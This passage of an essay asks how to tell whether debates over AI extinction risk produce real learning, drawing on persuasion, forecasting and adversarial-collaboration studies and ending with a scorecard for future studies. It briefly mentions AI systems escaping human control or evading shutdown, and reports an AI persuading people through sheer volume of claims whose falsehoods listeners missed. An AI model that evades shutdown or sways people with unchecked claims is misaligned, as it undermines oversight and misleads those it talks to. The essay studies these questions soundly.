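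Suppose Ann gives an event next year a 20% chance and Ben gives it 0.12%. They exchange no evidence, but both move to the midpoint, 10.06%. If the event doesn't happen, their average Brier loss falls from 0.020 to 0.010. If it does, the average falls from 0.819 to 0.809. Their average loss falls either way because Brier loss is the square of the error, so two moderate errors produce a smaller total loss than a large one and a small one with the same average. The same arithmetic applies to the Zurich students. If a group's forecasts move closer together around an unchanged average, their mean squared error must fall, even though the group as a whole knows no more than before.

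A fairer test would compare the forecasts people give after a discussion with the average of their first private forecasts, which an organiser could compute without holding a discussion. If the later forecasts are no better than that average, the participants have gained nothing from the discussion that simple averaging wouldn't have given them.

### When a better persuader wins

Debates about extinction involve arguments as well as numbers, so people might converge because one side argues more skilfully. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much skilled persuaders can change people's opinions. In their first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters,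 four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject. The AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, but those 43 still fell 4.1 points short. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

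The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Listeners were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

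Most of these results are correlations, and they concern ordinary people's attitudes to policies, which may shift more easily than a specialist's probability of extinction. But they weaken the inference that Ben must have learned something if he changed his mind after a long discussion. An AI moderator that supplied dozens of arguments for one side might close much of the gap whichever side it took. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning the AI to argue for a higher or lower estimate. If it moves people about equally far in both directions, its success is no evidence about which estimate is better.

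### Does the change last?

If people change their forecasts only to be polite, the change should fade after the discussion ends. Researchers can check for this by asking for private forecasts again months later and calculating how much of the original change remains.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions again in September 2026 among 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Measuring opinions only at the end of the conversation would have overstated the AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold.

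The 1.9 points that remained are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Stability therefore helps rule out politeness, but a lasting change can still be a mistake. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites work in which an AI offered evidence tailored to each person's conspiracy theory and produced a large and lasting fall in belief. Researchers could count this as success because they already knew which side had the facts wrong, which they don't know about extinction by 2100. A test of stability can also miss real learning, since people may forget good reasons as readily as bad ones, or may have good reason to change their minds again.

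### Telling learning from conformity

Follow-up forecasts alone would not show why people changed their minds. The 2023 project had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without debating. Including one would show how much people change their forecasts in response to news alone.

Organisers can also compare how each participant's estimates change for topics they have and haven't discussed. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, people privately estimated the prices of a set of paintings, discussed some of them in groups of five, and then privately revised their estimates for all of them. The undiscussed paintings served as the control. A study of existential risk could do the same with, say, AI and asteroids. If participants discuss only AI but lower their estimates for both risks, a change of mood or a new way of using small numbers is a likely explanation.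 Engineered pandemics would make a worse control, because someone who learns about AI may have good reason to change their estimate of that risk too.

Separate groups offer a further check, provided the organisers vary who is in them. Imagine one group with three people like Ann and one like Ben, and another with the proportions reversed. If both groups merely average their members' log-odds, the first will finish at about 6.2% and the second at about 0.45%. If some argument or fact is doing the work, both groups should finish near the same number despite their different starting points. (They might also do so because they share a mistake, which no comparison between groups can reveal.)

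Private forecasts are still worth collecting before, during and after such discussions, because they remove the embarrassment of contradicting a colleague in public. But the Zurich experiment shows that researchers have to combine them with other controls.

### Could each side write the other's case?

Ann and Ben might accept that they disagree but want to be sure they understand each other. Each could then restate the other's view until the other agrees it is accurate. This works well when a dispute comes from a misunderstanding, for example if Ann counts a future in which AI rules over a large human population as an existential catastrophe and Ben does not.

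The 2023 participants did well by this standard. Blake, a sceptic, put the concerned side's case by accusing his own side of smugness and of having "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn’t be an existential concern". But Rosenberg and colleagues never directly asked participants whether the other group had understood them, only what they thought of that group in general. In their lists of strong arguments for concern, the sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to include the need for caution about extreme dangers, even improbable ones. Concerned participants had less need of that argument because most of them did not think the danger improbable.

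Restating the other side's view cannot be the only criterion, because the gap of more than a hundredfold remained even after the two sides understood each other. This standard also relies on each side to judge the other's summaries, so a resentful opponent can reject every summary and a tired one can approve a bad one. The blind test suggested earlier, in which supporters of a view try to spot the versions that opponents wrote, would be harder to manipulate.

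### Finding the premise in dispute

Once disputants understand each other, they can identify which premises they disagree on. One way to measure a premise's contribution is to calculate how much of the gap between their forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, disappears when they adopt the same answer to it. In the earlier example where Ann and Ben nearly agreed about whether developers would build systems far more capable than people, their disagreement about the chance that such systems would cause extinction accounts for 94% of the gap.

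The method helps much less with Carlsmith's critic, whose disagreement is spread evenly over six premises. It also fails when one person lists the steps to doom, the other lists the steps to survival, and neither accepts the other's list.

Scientists who have worked with their opponents often value this kind of progress more than winning. Isch and colleagues found that the collaborations they studied most commonly led to a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. One team discovered that its results drastically contradicted an existing model partly because of an analytical choice the team had made. Another participant said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider". A similar result for existential risk would be a modest but real achievement, as long as the researchers could name the premise they had found.

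### Agreeing on tests in advance

Identifying the premise behind a disagreement is most useful if someone can test it. The criterion here is whether both sides sign a statement, before the results arrive, of what they will believe after each possible outcome. Researchers can later compare how far people's forecasts moved with how far they had promised to move them. The dispute over minority faces fits this standard well because Mellers and colleagues could run experiments that were directly relevant to what the two camps disagreed about.

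A test that both sides accept may still not address their central disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, explains why. The organisers want experiments about which every theory makes a prediction. A theory that does not directly address an experiment may need extra assumptions to predict its result, so its supporters have little confidence in that prediction. Trying to include every theory can also push the test towards a peripheral prediction. If that prediction fails, the theory's supporters can give up the extra assumptions and keep the theory.

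The 2023 question about whether the US would require testing before deployment had a similar weakness, because the answer would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe.

Signed statements should cover disappointing results too. One scientist told Isch and colleagues that the findings had not been statistically significant in either direction, so probably nobody had changed their mind. Another regretted something the team had failed to measure. Ann and Ben could say beforehand how they would treat an inconclusive evaluation of an AI system, or a predicted ability that fails to appear by the deadline. Otherwise, each could later interpret such a result to suit their existing view.

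### What would each side pay?

Ann and Ben could fail every test so far and still want the same thing done. To see when, take a measure that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8.2 billion × risk × 0.1

That is about 1 million lives at Ben's 0.12% and 164 million at Ann's 20%. If the measure itself would cause half a million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, both should accept it. If it would cause 10 million, Ann should accept it and Ben should refuse. If it would cause 200 million, both should refuse.

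Money gives the same pattern once they settle how much to spend per expected life saved.

| Spending limit per expected life | Highest cost Ben would accept | Highest cost Ann would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| $100,000 | $98 billion | $16 trillion |
| $1 million | $980 billion | $164 trillion |

They agree about every measure that costs less than Ben's limit and disagree about those that fall between the two limits. If they would spend up to $100,000 per life, a $5 billion research programme would be worth funding on either estimate, while a $1 trillion slowdown in AI development would be worth it only on Ann's. Ann's last figure is more than the world produces in a year, so nobody could use it to set a budget, but it shows that cost would hardly restrain someone who accepted both 20% and the calculation.

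One of the 2023 sceptics thought the size of the probability shouldn't matter to policy at all, because a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies were both far too high. This is right for measures that do little harm. Cutting the risk by a tenth would save about 5 million expected lives if the risk is 1%, and about 123 million if it is 25%. A measure that achieved this but caused a million deaths would therefore be worthwhile on either estimate, while one that caused 50 million deaths would be worthwhile only at 25%.

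The calculation counts only people alive now, but some people think extinction would be far worse than 8.2 billion deaths because it would also prevent all future generations. If Ann and Ben both count it as 100 times worse, all the limits in the table rise a hundredfold, and far more of the measures that governments might realistically consider fall below Ben's limit. If only Ben counts it that way, his limit comes close to Ann's, and the two could support almost the same policies because their difference in values happens to offset their difference in probability.

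Ann and Ben could agree that the AI measure is worth its price and still disagree about whether it should come first, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Suppose the measure costs $50 billion and some health programme could save a life for every $5,000. On Ben's estimate, the AI measure costs about $51,000 per expected life saved, so he would choose the health programme. On Ann's estimate, it costs about $300, so she would choose the AI measure.

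The weakest assumption is that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth on both views. In 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 9% if an enforced international pause on AI research lasted six months and 21.8% if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.09% and 0.10%. If the pause itself caused all of these differences, it would save about 1 billion expected lives on the first view and 820,000 on the second, a ratio of nearly 1,300, compared with 167 in the table. That reading is too simple, since people also infer things from the fact that a pause has happened. Still, a fair comparison requires each side's estimates of both how large the risk is and how well a measure would work.

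### The same policy for different reasons

People often settle practical questions without settling the theory behind them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these settlements "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment, for instance, can agree on a sentence. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such an agreement on AI policy between researchers who worry mainly about present harms and those who worry mainly about more advanced systems.

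There seems to be some basis for one. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compare those two groups in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* and find that both want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals and doubt that technology companies usually take their responsibilities seriously. They draw on published arguments instead of a survey, and they stress that many people fit neither stereotype. If their findings are correct, a government could adopt a fair number of policies without first deciding who is right about extinction.

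The main objection is that broad agreement of this kind can hide a dispute that reappears when a measure becomes expensive. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also wanted to reduce the harms of AI criticised the letter for drawing attention away from existing risks and towards speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues attribute such disputes, including those over which regulations are proportionate, partly to different views of how likely AI is to escape human control.

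People who agree on a policy can still disagree later if they support it for different reasons. Two people may both support testing AI systems before release, one to detect discrimination and the other to detect a capacity to evade shutdown. They will have to argue about those reasons when they choose the tests, and again when a system passes one and fails the other.

The agreement is still useful despite both problems, because a safety measure works the same way whatever its supporters' reasons. But asking people whether they favour "regulation" or "more safety research" will exaggerate how much they agree. Researchers would learn more by asking about specific measures at increasing prices and recording the price at which each person stops supporting them.

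### A scorecard to fix in advance

A future study could adopt the scorecard below and publish it before recruiting anyone. The thresholds are judgement calls, and another team might choose different ones, but it should choose them before seeing the data. Several rows require comparison groups, so a study would have to recruit many more people than the 22 who took part in 2023.

Adding the rows into a single score would be a mistake. A study that passed only the first row would probably have measured politeness or persuasion. A study that failed the first row but passed those on premises, tests and decisions would leave Ann at 20% and Ben at 0.12%, but it would still help both of them and anyone who had to act on their advice.

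| Criterion | What to fix beforehand | What would count as progress | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | One measure of the gap, such as the difference between medians in log-odds | The gap shrinks by at least a quarter more than among similar people who do not debate | People split the difference |
| Learning, as opposed to conformity | Separate groups with different mixes of opinion, and some questions that nobody discusses | Groups finish close together whatever their mix, and undiscussed estimates stay put | Every group shares the same bias |
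| Accuracy | A set of questions that will have answers within two years | Revised forecasts beat the average of the first private ones | Skill on these questions may not carry over to extinction |
| Understanding | A blind test in which each side writes the other's case | Judges cannot pick out the opponents' versions more often than chance | A fluent writer can miss why the case convinces people |
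| Premises | A list of premises that both sides accept | One or two premises account for at least half of the gap | The list leaves out a route to catastrophe |
| Tests | Signed forecasts for every outcome, including an inconclusive one | People later move in the promised direction, and at least half as far as they promised | The test concerns something peripheral |
| Stability | Private forecasts six months later, from debaters and a comparison group | At least half of the change due to the debate remains | A lasting belief can be false |
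| Decisions | Named measures, each at several prices | Both sides accept a higher price for at least one measure than they jointly accepted before | They may expect the measure to work for incompatible reasons |
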